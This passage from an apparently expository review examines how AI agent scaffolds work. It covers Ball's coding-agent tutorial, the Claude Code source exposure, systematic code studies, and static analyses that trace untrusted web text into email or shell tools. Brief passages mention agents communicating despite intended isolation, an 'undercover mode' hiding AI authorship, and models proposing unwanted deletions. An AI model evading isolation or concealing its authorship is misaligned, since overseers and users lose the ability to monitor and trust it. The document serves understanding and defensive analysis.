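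They respond that anyone who uses a questionnaire this way should first show that the correlation exists. One method is to train some models to misbehave in known ways and check whether the questionnaire detects them in a range of scaffolds and situations. None of the experiments above compares questionnaire answers with actions across enough models to establish whether the two correlate.

Even a good correlation would be more useful for choosing between models than for approving a particular agent, because it could hold across dozens of models and still be badly wrong about one model in one scaffold. Testing agents instead of bare models only partly solves this problem, because the scaffold can change after the test. A bank that tested the Qwen model with a reviewer would have ranked it first of the four. If the bank then removed the reviewer and made the model search the manual, it would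 be using the least compliant of the four.

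## What people learn by building or reading a scaffold

The bank's engineers could notice such a change by reading their own scaffold, because the reviewer and the manual search are both in its code. Some programmers recommend building a scaffold as well as reading one. Ptacek, whose ping agent was described at the start, doubts that anyone starts to understand agents until they have built something with one.

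### A code editor in under 400 lines

The best-known tutorial, *How to Build an Agent* (Ball, 2025), goes from an empty file to an agent that edits code in under 400 lines of Go. The first 90 lines are a chat program that resends the whole conversation to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at every turn.

Before writing any code for tools, Ball acted as the scaffold himself. He told Claude to reply with `get_weather` and a place name whenever he asked about the weather. When he asked about Munich, Claude replied `get_weather(Munich)`. Ball typed back that it was hot and humid, and Claude used this in a forecast-style answer. The exercise shows that a tool call is text in an agreed format, which has no effect until a person or program acts on it.

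Ball then gave Claude the description of a file-reading tool but left out the code to run it. When he asked what was in `main.go`, Claude replied that it would read the file, but nothing further happened because the program printed the reply and ignored the tool request. Once he added the missing code, Claude could read files. Adding a second tool, for listing files, brought the program to about 190 lines. A third tool let Claude replace text in a file or create a new one.

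With these three tools, Claude wrote a small JavaScript program that counted to 100. When asked to make it stop at 15, Claude changed the number and then corrected a comment that still gave the old one, although Ball's code contains nothing about comments. Ball had to run the program himself because the agent had no tool for running anything.

Ball sums up an agent as "an LLM, a loop, and enough tokens", and calls the rest of a commercial product "elbow grease". Other teaching programs are just as short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete 18-line loop of a prototype called Ark, including a limit on iterations that Ball's loop lacks. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) builds a small agent modelled on Codex and suggests that users of large products rarely notice the loop because retries, configuration, saved sessions and progress displays often bury it.

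### Lessons about the machinery and about the model

Some of what builders learn applies to any model, such as how the program resends the history and how quickly the context window fills. Ptacek rolled his eyes at the phrase "context engineering" until he wrote an agent and found that it described an ordinary programming problem.

Other lessons are specific to one model at one time. Ball found by experiment that Claude 3.7 was good at text replacement, so he chose that method for his editing tool. He also marked folders with a slash in the file listing, and says the only way to find out whether a model understands such a format is to try it.

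Ball's editing tool shows how the two kinds of fact combine. Claude reads in the tool's description that the old text must occur exactly once in the file, but the function replaces every occurrence. To create a file, Claude sends an empty string as the old text. If a file with that name already exists, Go's replacement function inserts the new text at the start and after every character, and the tool saves the result. Anyone who knows Go can work this out from the code, but how often it would happen can't be learned from the code, because it depends on whether Claude checks for an existing file. In one of Ball's runs, Claude listed the folder before creating a file, and in another it created one without looking.

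Builders also tend to conclude that most of an agent's ability comes from the model. Ptacek tells readers that they could write their own Claude Code but couldn't replicate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Builders who write a few hundred lines and then watch the agent do things they never coded have good evidence that a short scaffold is enough for some tasks. But the tutorials use only a few small tasks and a single scaffold, so they can't show how much a better scaffold would add. The fixed-model comparisons described earlier are the right test of that, and in some of them the scaffold made a large difference.

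Building a first agent also teaches people little about reliability. *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, tells readers that a few lines of code will produce a "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable agent". That seems fairer than the impression Ball's enthusiasm gives. Huntley (2025), in *how to build a coding agent*, agrees with Ball that most people don't realise how easy agents are to build, but their views aren't independent, since both worked on the coding agent Amp. Readers can check the claim about length themselves, because Ball prints the whole program.

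Building a scaffold also makes people choose how much to leave to the model. The code for an agent that looks for security flaws could send the model every file in a project, one at a time, or it could let the model pick the files. Ptacek compares this choice to a dial. An agent with every step written out won't do anything unexpected, good or bad. He thinks people can only find the right setting by trying, and that each attempt takes about half an hour.

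### Does building an agent improve predictions or trust?

No published study seems to have tested whether building an agent scaffold makes people better at predicting what agents do or changes how much they trust them, so the evidence for Ptacek's view is testimony. In Conffab's *How to Build an Agent in JavaScript*, a talk based on Ball's tutorial, the speaker finds it hard to trust a tool without a strong mental model of how it works. That is a reason to want such a model, but it doesn't show that building one leads to trust that the tool deserves.

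The closest experiment is in *Neural Transparency* (2025), where participants wrote a system prompt for a chatbot and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show various traits. Their predictions tended to rise and fall with the measured traits, but they overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. A system prompt is part of a scaffold, and the participants made these errors about prompts they had written themselves, so builders should be cautious about their own forecasts.

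Studies of related activities mostly measure understanding. Students in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) trained a small language model. Afterwards, misconceptions in their explanations of a model's mistakes, such as the idea that it had searched the web badly, fell from 37 mentions to 10. Training a model teaches something different from building a scaffold, though. In an agent with a search tool, a bad web search can cause a wrong answer, and a student would need to know about the scaffold to judge whether it had.

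Children who built chatbots in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reported more understanding of AI, more awareness that chatbots make things up, and more confidence that they could build a trustworthy one. These are self-reports, so the children may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The effect on trust is harder to isolate. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model being trained, and 133 others were a control group. The first group reported AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher. Trust fell in both groups, so the role-play itself may not have affected it. Both sets of materials discussed the limits of AI, which may explain the drop.

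When a system is simple enough for people to form a correct mental model of it, those who do tend to predict it better. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) found that participants whose explanation fully matched an algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 90% for those whose explanation was a close match. Most participants used some other explanation, and a few of them still predicted well. A scaffold's approval rules are short enough to learn this way, but a model's billions of weights are not. So if building an agent helps people predict it, it probably helps more with whether the agent will ask before deleting a file than with whether it will try to delete one. A study could test this by asking people who had built an agent, and people who had only used one, both kinds of question.

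### The Claude Code source exposure

Most people who want to know how a scaffold works will read one instead of building one. On 31 March 2026, they unexpectedly got the chance to read Claude Code, one of the most popular. Anthropic had released version 2.1.88 with a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code in a released program to the original. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed it and posted a link.

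The archive held about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. By the time Anthropic withdrew the package, developers had made more than 40,000 copies, according to The Batch's *Inside Claude Code*. The company called the release "a packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it exposed no customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, adds that an early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025, and that this release didn't expose the model's weights. Readers therefore got only what Ptacek says a programmer could write alone.

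Many of their findings concerned the tools, permission checks, saved notes and compaction described earlier. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the prompts include an instruction for Claude to treat its own memory as a hint and check it against the actual files. Reading the code shows that Claude receives this instruction, but not how often Claude follows it.

Claude Code also searches users' messages for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was unhappy, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. A developer who had analysed the code told the magazine that this is a measure of product quality and doesn't change the model's replies. A reader can check whether it changes the replies by following the result of the search through the program. The code doesn't show what Anthropic does with the record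 afterwards, because that happens on the company's servers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the use of such data a separate question of governance.

Readers also found an "undercover mode" with instructions to keep Anthropic's internal names and any sign of AI authorship out of contributions to public projects. Scientific American describes the mode as operating when people use the tool on public code, whereas VentureBeat takes it as evidence of how Anthropic makes its own contributions. The difference matters to customers. To tell which account is right, a reader has to find the condition that turns the mode on, as well as the text of the instructions.

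The same care applies to features that Anthropic had built but not released. The Batch lists several behind switches that were set to "false" when Anthropic compiled the published version:

- Kairos, an agent that would keep working in the background, with a process called autoDream for merging and pruning its memories
- a voice interface
- Ultraplan, which would send demanding planning work to the cloud
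- Buddy, a character that comments on the user's work

None of these could run in the copy users had installed, but VentureBeat describes Kairos largely in the present tense, as though it were already tidying people's notes overnight. Some switches had also changed by the time of the reports. Axios lists remote control from a phone among the features that were in the code but switched off, then notes that Anthropic had already rolled it out.

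One widely quoted finding came from a comment, a note that programmers write for each other and the program ignores. According to the comment, version 8 of an unreleased model, code-named Capybara, made false claims 29 to 30% of the time, up from 16.7% in version 4. Someone at Anthropic had to run the model and count its false claims to get these figures, because they can't be worked out from the scaffold. The comment became public through the same accident as the code. The reports don't define a false claim, so the figures are hard to compare with anything else.

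### Two systematic readings of source code

Journalists and developers looked through the Claude Code files for anything surprising. Researchers on two projects read scaffolds more methodically, asking the same questions about each one.

Rombaut started with 22 candidate scaffolds and kept the 13 that were built for programming, had readable source code and differed from each other in design. He studied one recorded version of each, since several were changing while he worked. He first compared Aider and OpenHands, because they are so unlike each other, and added questions until his list covered the differences between them. The final list has 12 dimensions in three groups: how the loop decides what to do, how the agent reaches tools and files, and how the scaffold manages context, records and models.

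Rombaut noted the file and line that support each claim. This matters because he worked alone and used language models to navigate unfamiliar code. He says he checked their output against the source, and the line numbers let anyone else do the same.

His method reveals differences that the usual academic labels miss, since by those labels all thirteen agents "use tools, have memory and plan". Their designs are similar where something outside the scaffold constrains them, as with edit formats and command isolation, but differ where nobody has settled on an answer, as with compaction. Even the basic loop varies. Eight of the scaffolds have an ordinary `while` loop, but Cline uses a function that calls itself, and Prometheus uses a compiled state graph.

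Rombaut didn't measure success rates, because the available scores came from agents running different models and he considered the model a larger influence than the scaffold. He can therefore show that Moatless Tools searches a tree of possible edits, but not that this fixes more bugs. He is less careful when he says that studies of trajectories observe what agents do, while scaffold code determines why. The code can explain why a run ended at turn 100, but not why the model spent the last forty turns repeating itself.

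Barbaste and colleagues divided each of their eleven systems into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety, agent coordination, and extensions. They read versions from July 2026. They had already studied eight of the systems in April, so they could compare versions of those eight three months apart.

Over those three months the products grew more alike. Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for its hooks (points at which users can attach their own commands) and added a feature that imports Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands began to read Claude Code's plugin format. Several scaffolds also moved rules about behaviour from their prompts into configuration, which makes the effect of those rules easier to establish from the code. All eleven scaffolds in the larger group still find code by searching for exact text, file names and syntax,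 and none uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

Comparing versions of a scaffold shows what changed, but not whether users got a better agent. Barbaste and colleagues aimed to describe scaffolds, not rank them, and they dropped benchmark scores from their main table because the scores were self-reported and came from different models. For the same reason, their remark that small and large scaffolds score alike is much less well supported than their findings about the code.

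Their comparison over time also doesn't cover how Claude Code had changed by July, because its newest available source was the copy from March. They warn that the current program may differ from their account.

### Questions that the code answers

Someone examining a particular scaffold can use the questions below instead of all 12 dimensions. They cover most of what a user would want to know, and the last column answers them for Ball's agent.

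| Question | Where to look | Ball's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools can the model call? | Tool definitions and the list that registers them; settings for outside tool servers | Three, for reading, listing and editing files |
| What does the model receive? | The function that calls the model; prompt templates; code that loads instruction files and notes | The whole conversation and the tool descriptions |
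| What does the scaffold cut? | Code for compaction and for trimming output | Nothing |
| Which model replies? | Model settings; code that chooses between providers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under a name that ends in "latest" |
| What does it save or report? | Session storage; telemetry code, which sends usage data to the maker | It saves no record of the conversation |
| What needs approval? | Permission rules and modes; sandbox settings | Nothing |
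| What happens when a tool fails? | The tool's own function and the code that calls it | The model usually gets the error text |
| When does it stop? | The main loop, its limits and its error handling | It waits for the user when a reply has no tool call, and has no step limit |

In a large product, each cell in the middle column may stand for dozens of files. The function that calls the model is often a good place to start reading, because everything the model receives passes through it. From there a reader can work backwards to the prompts and the history, and forwards to the code that handles tool calls.

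A tool's description may not match what its code enforces, as with OpenCode's editing tool. The description of Ball's file-reading tool specifies a relative path in the working folder, but the function opens whatever path it receives, so the agent can read any file that the user's account can. A badly formed read request also crashes the program and loses the conversation, whereas a badly formed request to Ball's editing tool returns an error message, so Claude can try again.

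Checks like these can correct consequential mistakes. The workshop *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who believes a coding agent can't read the files listed in `.gitignore`. That file tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out, and people often list files containing passwords there. If the belief is wrong, the agent may send the passwords to the company that runs the model. A reader of Ball's program can settle the question from about ten lines, which don't check `.gitignore`. Another scaffold might check it, so the answer has to come from the scaffold the person uses.

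### Versions, remote settings and closed products

A finding from reading a scaffold's code holds only for the version that was read. The exposed copy of Claude Code was version 2.1.88, and by July Anthropic had reached 2.1.206. Barbaste and colleagues had to revise three of their observations after one quarter. Anyone who relies on such a finding should record the version with it and check again after an update, particularly if the program updates itself.

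Some behaviour can change without an update. The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) describes switches in Claude Code that can change mid-session, and centrally managed settings that override the user's own. Someone reading the code can see what each position of such a switch does, but not which position it is in today. The switches that hid Kairos were easier to interpret because Anthropic had fixed them when it compiled the program, so they were off for everyone with that copy.

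Even in Ball's program, Anthropic controls some things. The model's name includes the word "latest", so Anthropic decides which version replies. Ball also points out that Anthropic's servers wrap his tool descriptions in another system prompt, which isn't in his code.

Readers can't simply open the source code of a closed product. Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic publishes it only in compiled form, and Barbaste and colleagues could include it only because of the accident in March. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open but has not published the source of its successor, Antigravity CLI, so Barbaste and colleagues describe the version they studied as the last major open one in its line. Determined people can still recover part of a closed scaffold by taking the compiled program apart. The Register reports that details of Claude Code obtained this way had circulated for months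 before the source appeared, and Axios reports that Anthropic responded to one such effort with a takedown notice.

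## What program analysis can establish from scaffold code

Rombaut read the scaffolds he studied one at a time, as did Barbaste and colleagues. Static analysis, which derives facts about a program from its code without running it, can automate part of this reading and cover thousands of projects. The linters that some scaffolds run after each edit are a simple form of static analysis.

### Possible runs and actual runs

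Suppose an office assistant has three tools. `search_web` returns text from web pages, `read_report` opens files in one folder, and `send_email` sends one message but rejects addresses outside the company. The scaffold ends the run after ten tool calls.

| Question | Answer from the code |
|---|---|
| Which tools can the model call? | These three |
| Can text from a web page end up in an email? | Yes, because the text enters the context and the model then writes the email |
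| Can an email go to an outside address? | No, because `send_email` checks every address |
| How many emails can one run send? | At most ten |
| Will the assistant search the web before it sends an email? | The code doesn't settle this |

The first four answers hold for every run, whichever model the company uses. The last depends on which tools the model picks. A run of ten calls can use the three tools in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences, before counting differences in the searches, files and messages. Of those sequences, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ contain no email, but these counts don't show how likely an email is, because the model might send one in every run or never send any.

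An analysis can determine whether the assistant could send an email after reading a report without going through every order of calls. It only needs to track the number of calls so far, from 0 to 10, and whether any of them opened a report, which makes at most 22 situations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes research that takes this approach, treating the model as a source of unpredictable choices within a fixed set of states and checking a rule against every state. According to the survey, exhaustive checking becomes impractical as plans get longer and the vocabulary for describing them grows.

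Before an agent runs, a program can make some useful checks that don't involve paths. *Agents as Software* (2026) lists several, such as looking for contradictory sections in a prompt or an unfilled placeholder.

### How AgentFlow follows data to a tool

Many real projects are harder to analyse because they rely on an agent framework. Conventional static analysis builds a call graph, which shows which functions can call which others. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no line of the program calls the email tool. The programmer only lists `send_email` among an agent's tools, and the framework calls it later if the model selects it, so an ordinary call graph misses this call.

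The example has two agents. ResearchAgent can search the web and hand the task over to OpsAgent, which can send email once somebody approves the message. The agents also share a stored session. AgentFlow, the researchers' analysis program, recovers the connections in three stages:

1. It looks for the framework's own constructs, such as the code that creates an agent or registers a tool. It recognises 143 of these from five frameworks. It also traces each name back to its definition, so the entry `send_email` leads to the email tool and its approval setting.
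2. Within each agent, it connects the prompt, model, tools and memory. The link from OpsAgent to the email tool passes through the approval step.
3. Between agents, it adds the handover and the shared session, because either can carry text from one agent to the other.

The result is a graph that records which parts belong together, where control can pass and where data can flow. It shows that text found by ResearchAgent can reach OpsAgent and end up in an email, subject to approval, but it doesn't show whether this will ever happen.

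AgentFlow then searches the graph and reports a risk wherever a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and text from the agent can enter that tool's arguments. Security researchers call this taint analysis because it marks untrusted input as tainted and follows it through the program.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. It reported 4,357 risky paths in 238 (4.4%) of the projects. In 129 of these 238 projects, a risky path led to a tool that sends something outside the program, and in 41, one led to a tool that runs commands or code. Half of all the projects took about 14 seconds or less to analyse.

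Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path from prompt to tool existed, but AgentFlow had overestimated how dangerous the tool was. For example, the tool could read a database but not change it. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in 9, most of which used custom wrappers or attached their tools while running.

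The researchers describe AgentFlow as an over-approximation, meaning that its graph includes more than will happen. The misses show that this is true only of the constructs it recognises, so the absence of a report doesn't establish that a project is safe. AgentFlow also doesn't cover products such as Claude Code and Hermes. The large scaffolds don't use general-purpose frameworks, so a method that depends on recognising those frameworks would find little to analyse in them.

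AgentFlow mostly treats each tool as a single unit. *ACaM* (2026) describes a system that determines what a tool can do from its code rather than its description. That would help with tools like Ball's file reader, whose description doesn't match its code. ACaM uses a language model for the few questions that static analysis can't answer, but the model can't override what the analysis has established.

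### Loops without an effective limit

Static analysis can also check whether anything forces an agent to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the open-source project Bisheng, whose code keeps calling the model as long as its replies contain a tool call. Each time a reply contains a web search call, the program adds the exchange to the history and calls the model again. A `break` statement near the end exits only a smaller loop inside the main one. The main loop ends if the model replies without a tool call, but nothing forces the model to do that.

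The researchers' program, IAL-Scan, looks for such cases in four steps:

1. It translates code from eight frameworks into a common form and builds a graph of model calls, tool calls, retries and handovers.
2. It finds feedback paths, where the program can return to a step it has already carried out.
3. It keeps the paths that an agent can reach and that either cost money or lengthen the history on each round.
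4. It identifies what decides whether the loop continues, then checks whether an effective limit covers the whole path.

A limit in the code may not cover the whole execution path. If an agent may take ten turns but an outer loop restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects its work, the limit applies only to each run, and the outer loop can go on indefinitely. IAL-Scan also doesn't count an exit as a limit if the model decides when to take it. Ptacek's ping program has no limit by that standard, yet it stopped after three pings, so a loop without a limit may still end quickly every time.

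IAL-Scan found 340 possible missing limits in 6,549 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74 reports, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms had limits that were hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The reviewers confirmed the 68 missing limits by reading code, not by observing runaway agents.

Much of that precision comes from the language model. Static analysis produced the same 340 candidates in three runs, but the number of confirmed cases that passed the filter ranged from 60 to 68. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-5.5, only 41 passed. Hou and colleagues count 272 of the 340 candidates as false positives, but they describe a manual review of only the 74 reports. Some of the candidates that GPT-5.5 discarded may therefore have been real.

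The researchers also had Codex look for the same problem in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found candidates. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases and used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan. This comparison favours IAL-Scan, which had supplied both the projects and the list of confirmed cases. When the researchers reviewed the extra alerts from Codex and from a simpler method based on a language model, they found seven real cases that IAL-Scan had missed.

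### From a possible path to a vulnerability

A third system, AgentSecGraph, covers fewer projects but lists every operation that might matter for security, such as running a command or writing a file. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, applied it to 67 projects with 37,542 source files. It listed 23,866 operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. It found evidence that outside input, such as an argument written by the model, could influence 41% of them, and it found a possible safeguard for 13%.

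Cui uses three tools to illustrate why the surrounding code matters. All three contain the same instruction to run a command, so a search for dangerous instructions would treat them alike. The first tool puts text from the agent straight into the command. The second replaces that text with a fixed value first, so the agent has no influence on the command. The third compares the text with a list of allowed commands.

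Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. Safeguards or restrictions on use made the other 20 acceptable. The 22 weren't a random sample, so these proportions don't apply to all 23,866 operations. AgentSecGraph analyses mainly the code close to each operation, so it can miss influence from further away.

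### What a shell tool does to the answer

All three systems can miss problems. A sound analysis is one that misses none, so it has to allow for everything the program might do. For an agent, this means considering every reply the scaffold would accept, however unlikely. In the notation used earlier, the analysis ignores the probabilities in $\pi$ and considers every action the scaffold would carry out.

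The answers for the office assistant are still useful under this rule, because its tools are narrow. If the company replaced `read_report` with a general shell tool, the model could write any command, and the analysis would have to report that the assistant might read, change or delete anything its user account can. The restriction on email would no longer hold either, because a shell command could send a message without using `send_email`. The limit of ten tool calls would remain, but one call could start a program that sends a thousand messages.

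This answer is correct but almost uninformative, because it would be the same for a model that never sends an unwanted email and for one that sends them every day. It becomes somewhat more informative if the code runs in a sandbox and the analysis includes the sandbox's settings. For instance, if the sandbox blocks all network access for shell commands, the restriction on email holds again.

The alternative is to leave out paths that seem unlikely or harmless, which gives up the guarantee. IAL-Scan, for example, discards loops that usually end safely, such as those that fetch successive pages of results. A developer who wants to know what to check first will probably prefer the shorter list. Someone who must establish that an agent can't leak a file needs the sound analysis, and so needs an agent with narrow tools or a strict sandbox.

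### Whether prediction runs into the halting problem

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, argue that predicting whether an agent will carry out a particular action is "mathematically equivalent to the Halting Problem", the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every program and input. Problems that no program can solve in every case are called undecidable.

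The proof supposes that a perfect checker for agents exists. For any program M, one can write an agent instructed to simulate M, and to delete the computer's files if and only if M stops. A checker that could determine whether this agent ever deletes the files could also determine whether M stops. Turing showed that this is impossible in general, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof requires an agent that can simulate any program for as long as necessary. Shi and colleagues cite a paper about security attacks to support this assumption, but two other papers support it better. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single model with fixed numerical precision can't meet this requirement, whereas an agent can if it has a loop and a memory that grows with the length of the calculation. *Computability of Agentic Systems*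 (Viriyasuthee, 2026) likewise shows that a model with a finite context has only a fixed number of possible states, and that unlimited external memory can remove this restriction.

These proofs concern what some agent could do with a model constructed for the purpose, but ordinary models make mistakes. When Qiao and colleagues had an agent running GLM-4.5-Air evaluate 1,300 arithmetic expressions one operation at a time, it got 83% right, though no expression had more than 30 operations. An agent like that would be unlikely to simulate a long program correctly.

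More importantly, many agents have limits that the proof leaves out. The original office assistant makes at most ten tool calls. If the scaffold also limits the length of every reply and tool result, and the time each tool can take, only finitely many runs are possible. A checker could in principle go through them all and always reach an answer. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make the same point about loops in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Putting a model that always finishes its reply into an open-ended loop can make the whole system undecidable, and ending the loop after a fixed number of steps makes it decidable again.

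The check is possible only in principle, because a reply of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possibilities. Shi and colleagues could fairly respond that a check nobody can finish is no better than an impossible one. But a problem that is merely too large can often be made smaller. The question about reports and emails needed only 22 situations, because the wording of the messages didn't affect the answer. An undecidable problem has no method that works in every case, however we group the possibilities.

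Shi and colleagues also go too far in saying that fixed permissions can't govern agents. A rule that refuses to delete files works without predicting whether the agent will try. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a monitor that observes every action and can stop each one can exactly enforce a ban on named actions. The paper's impossibility result applies to judging a model's output in advance. If the model can produce any text and the policy is undecidable, every checker gets infinitely many outputs wrong. The result doesn't establish how often a checker errs in ordinary use, and it doesn't apply when output length is limited.

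Shi and colleagues also make a more convincing argument, which doesn't depend on the halting problem. An agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password reset links. Both uses require the same permission, so a rule that only allows or blocks reading can't allow one use and block the other.

Program analysis can fail to predict what an agent will do even when the halting problem plays no part. Suppose a program sends one email to a model, lets it choose between `archive` and `delete`, carries out the choice and stops. The program always halts, and an analysis can list both possible runs. But the code doesn't determine which tool the model will choose, because that depends on the model's weights and the email's contents.

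## Why scaffold code alone does not predict an agent's behaviour

Suppose a program lets a model archive or delete each of 50 emails, all of which the user wants to keep. The chance of losing at least one is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, with a model that chooses `delete` for one email in a thousand, and $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or over 99%, with a model that chooses it for one in ten. The code is the same in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from it which figure applies.

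### The argument and its premises

The general argument has three premises:

1. The scaffold's code fixes the rule $c$ that builds the context, and the actions that the scaffold will carry out.
2. The model's weights fix the policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each response to a context.
3. The environment supplies the observations.

If all three hold, agents running the same code can behave in many ways, because the weights or the environment can change while the code doesn't. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar division: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes."

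Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write the probability of a whole run as a product. With the context rule written out, it is

$$P(\tau) = w(x)\,p_0(o_0 \mid x)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid c(h_t))\,E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $w(x)$ is how often the task $x$ comes up, and $p_0$ is the probability of the first observation. The history $h_t$ contains the task and all observations and actions up to step $t$, and $E$ is the probability of the environment's next response. Reading the code reveals $c$ but none of these probabilities, except that any run containing an action the scaffold always refuses has probability zero.

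### Scaffold code that depends on the model

A scaffold's code determines how it builds a context, but some of the material in that context comes from the model. When a scaffold compacts its history, for example, a model usually writes the summary that the next call will receive. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) uses the term "LLM-dependent harness code" for code whose data or control flow depends on a model's output, and describes it as an important target for testing because a mistake there can spread to later steps. Someone reading this code can work out how it handles the model's output but can't tell what that output will be.

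The code also doesn't determine which permitted actions the model will request. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes what the model proposes from what the scaffold executes. One call to the model may lead to several executed actions or to none. If a model proposes ten deletions and the scaffold blocks them all, the files are unchanged, but the user would probably want to know that the model proposed them.

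### Recognising a model by how it works

If the weights fix the agent's choices, different models should behave differently in an unchanged scaffold. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tested whether the differences are large enough to identify the model. Their method, LIDAR, gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

| Task | Version A | Version B |
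|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The agent decides whether to test its fix | The instructions require a test |
| Run the tests, then fix a function that recognises even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Change how a program tidies usernames, without editing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test contradicts the instructions |

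The six runs produce 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tested its last edit and whether it investigated the temporary error or just retried. LIDAR compares these with measurements from 15 earlier rounds for each known model, allowing for how much each measurement normally varies.

LIDAR identified the right model out of 24 in 91.4% of tests in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. LIDAR was less accurate when the tests included models for which it had no reference data. It then correctly identified the model for 71 to 76% of samples from known models and wrongly attributed 12 to 15% of samples from unknown models to known ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 80%.

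In one set of OpenCode runs on the blank-text task, with no instruction to test, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 also reread the edited file before replying. MiniMax M3 looked up related uses of the function and ran the tests. OpenCode's code allowed all three approaches, and nothing in it indicated that MiniMax M3 would be the one to run the tests.

However, the accuracy figures show only that models have recognisable habits, and not all of these habits matter to a user. LIDAR uses many small differences, including some in how the agent words its messages. A model could be easy to recognise from where it puts its explanations and still do the work as well as another.

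The habits also depend on the scaffold. Wang and colleagues collected separate reference data for each scaffold, and *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this was necessary. In its experiment, fourteen models looked up information on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a script on the page recorded each click, scroll and key press and when it happened. A classifier trained and tested on recordings from the same scaffold identified individual models with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false identifications) of up to 96%. When the researchers tested it on a different scaffold, it did little better than chance. One scaffold gave the models only screenshots, while the other added the page's HTML text, so the models received very different contexts. Training on recordings from both scaffolds brought the average F1 score to between 74%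 and 81%.

These results are consistent with the second premise. The weights fix how a model responds to any given context, but $c$ determines which contexts it receives, so knowing the model without the scaffold is not enough to predict the agent's behaviour either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make this point about questionnaires.

Settings outside the weights also affect $\pi$. Software can rule out tokens that don't fit a required format and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. Vats and Golev left such settings at the provider's defaults and warn that these can change between runs. The second premise is accurate only if $\pi$ includes both the weights and these settings, some of which may be on the provider's servers instead of in the scaffold's code.

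### How the environment changes a run

LIDAR's temporary error illustrates the third premise. After the error, the agent responds to an observation that comes from neither the scaffold's code nor the model's weights. An agent that never runs the affected test never sees the error, so the agent's choices partly determine what it observes.

Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of task. They combined four scaffolds with up to four models on six benchmarks and, with some additional settings, collected 52,168 runs. For each pairing of model $m$ and scaffold $h$, they measured how often the agent finished normally with something the benchmark could grade, whether or not it was correct. They then compared this rate, $v_{m,h}$, with what the averages would predict:

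$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_m - v_h + v$$

Here $v_m$ is the model's average across scaffolds, $v_h$ is the scaffold's average across models, and $v$ is the overall average. Suppose the overall average is 80%, a model averages 90% and a scaffold averages 85%. The model is 10 points above average and the scaffold is 5 points above, so the predicted score for the pair is 95%. If the pair scores 88%, $\Delta$ is −7 points.

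Zhang and colleagues found that these deviations change sign from one benchmark to another. The same model and scaffold may therefore finish normally more often than expected on one kind of task and less often on another.

An environment can also contain things its designers didn't intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents communicated with each other even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

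### The question-splitting scaffold as a test case

The map-reduce scaffold in Gringras's experiment is a good test of this argument because its main fault is easy to find in the code. The program doesn't pass the answer options to the workers, which helps explain why multiple-choice scores changed. But the code doesn't guarantee that the workers never see the options, because the model writes the sub-questions and could copy the options into them, though it rarely did in the logged runs.

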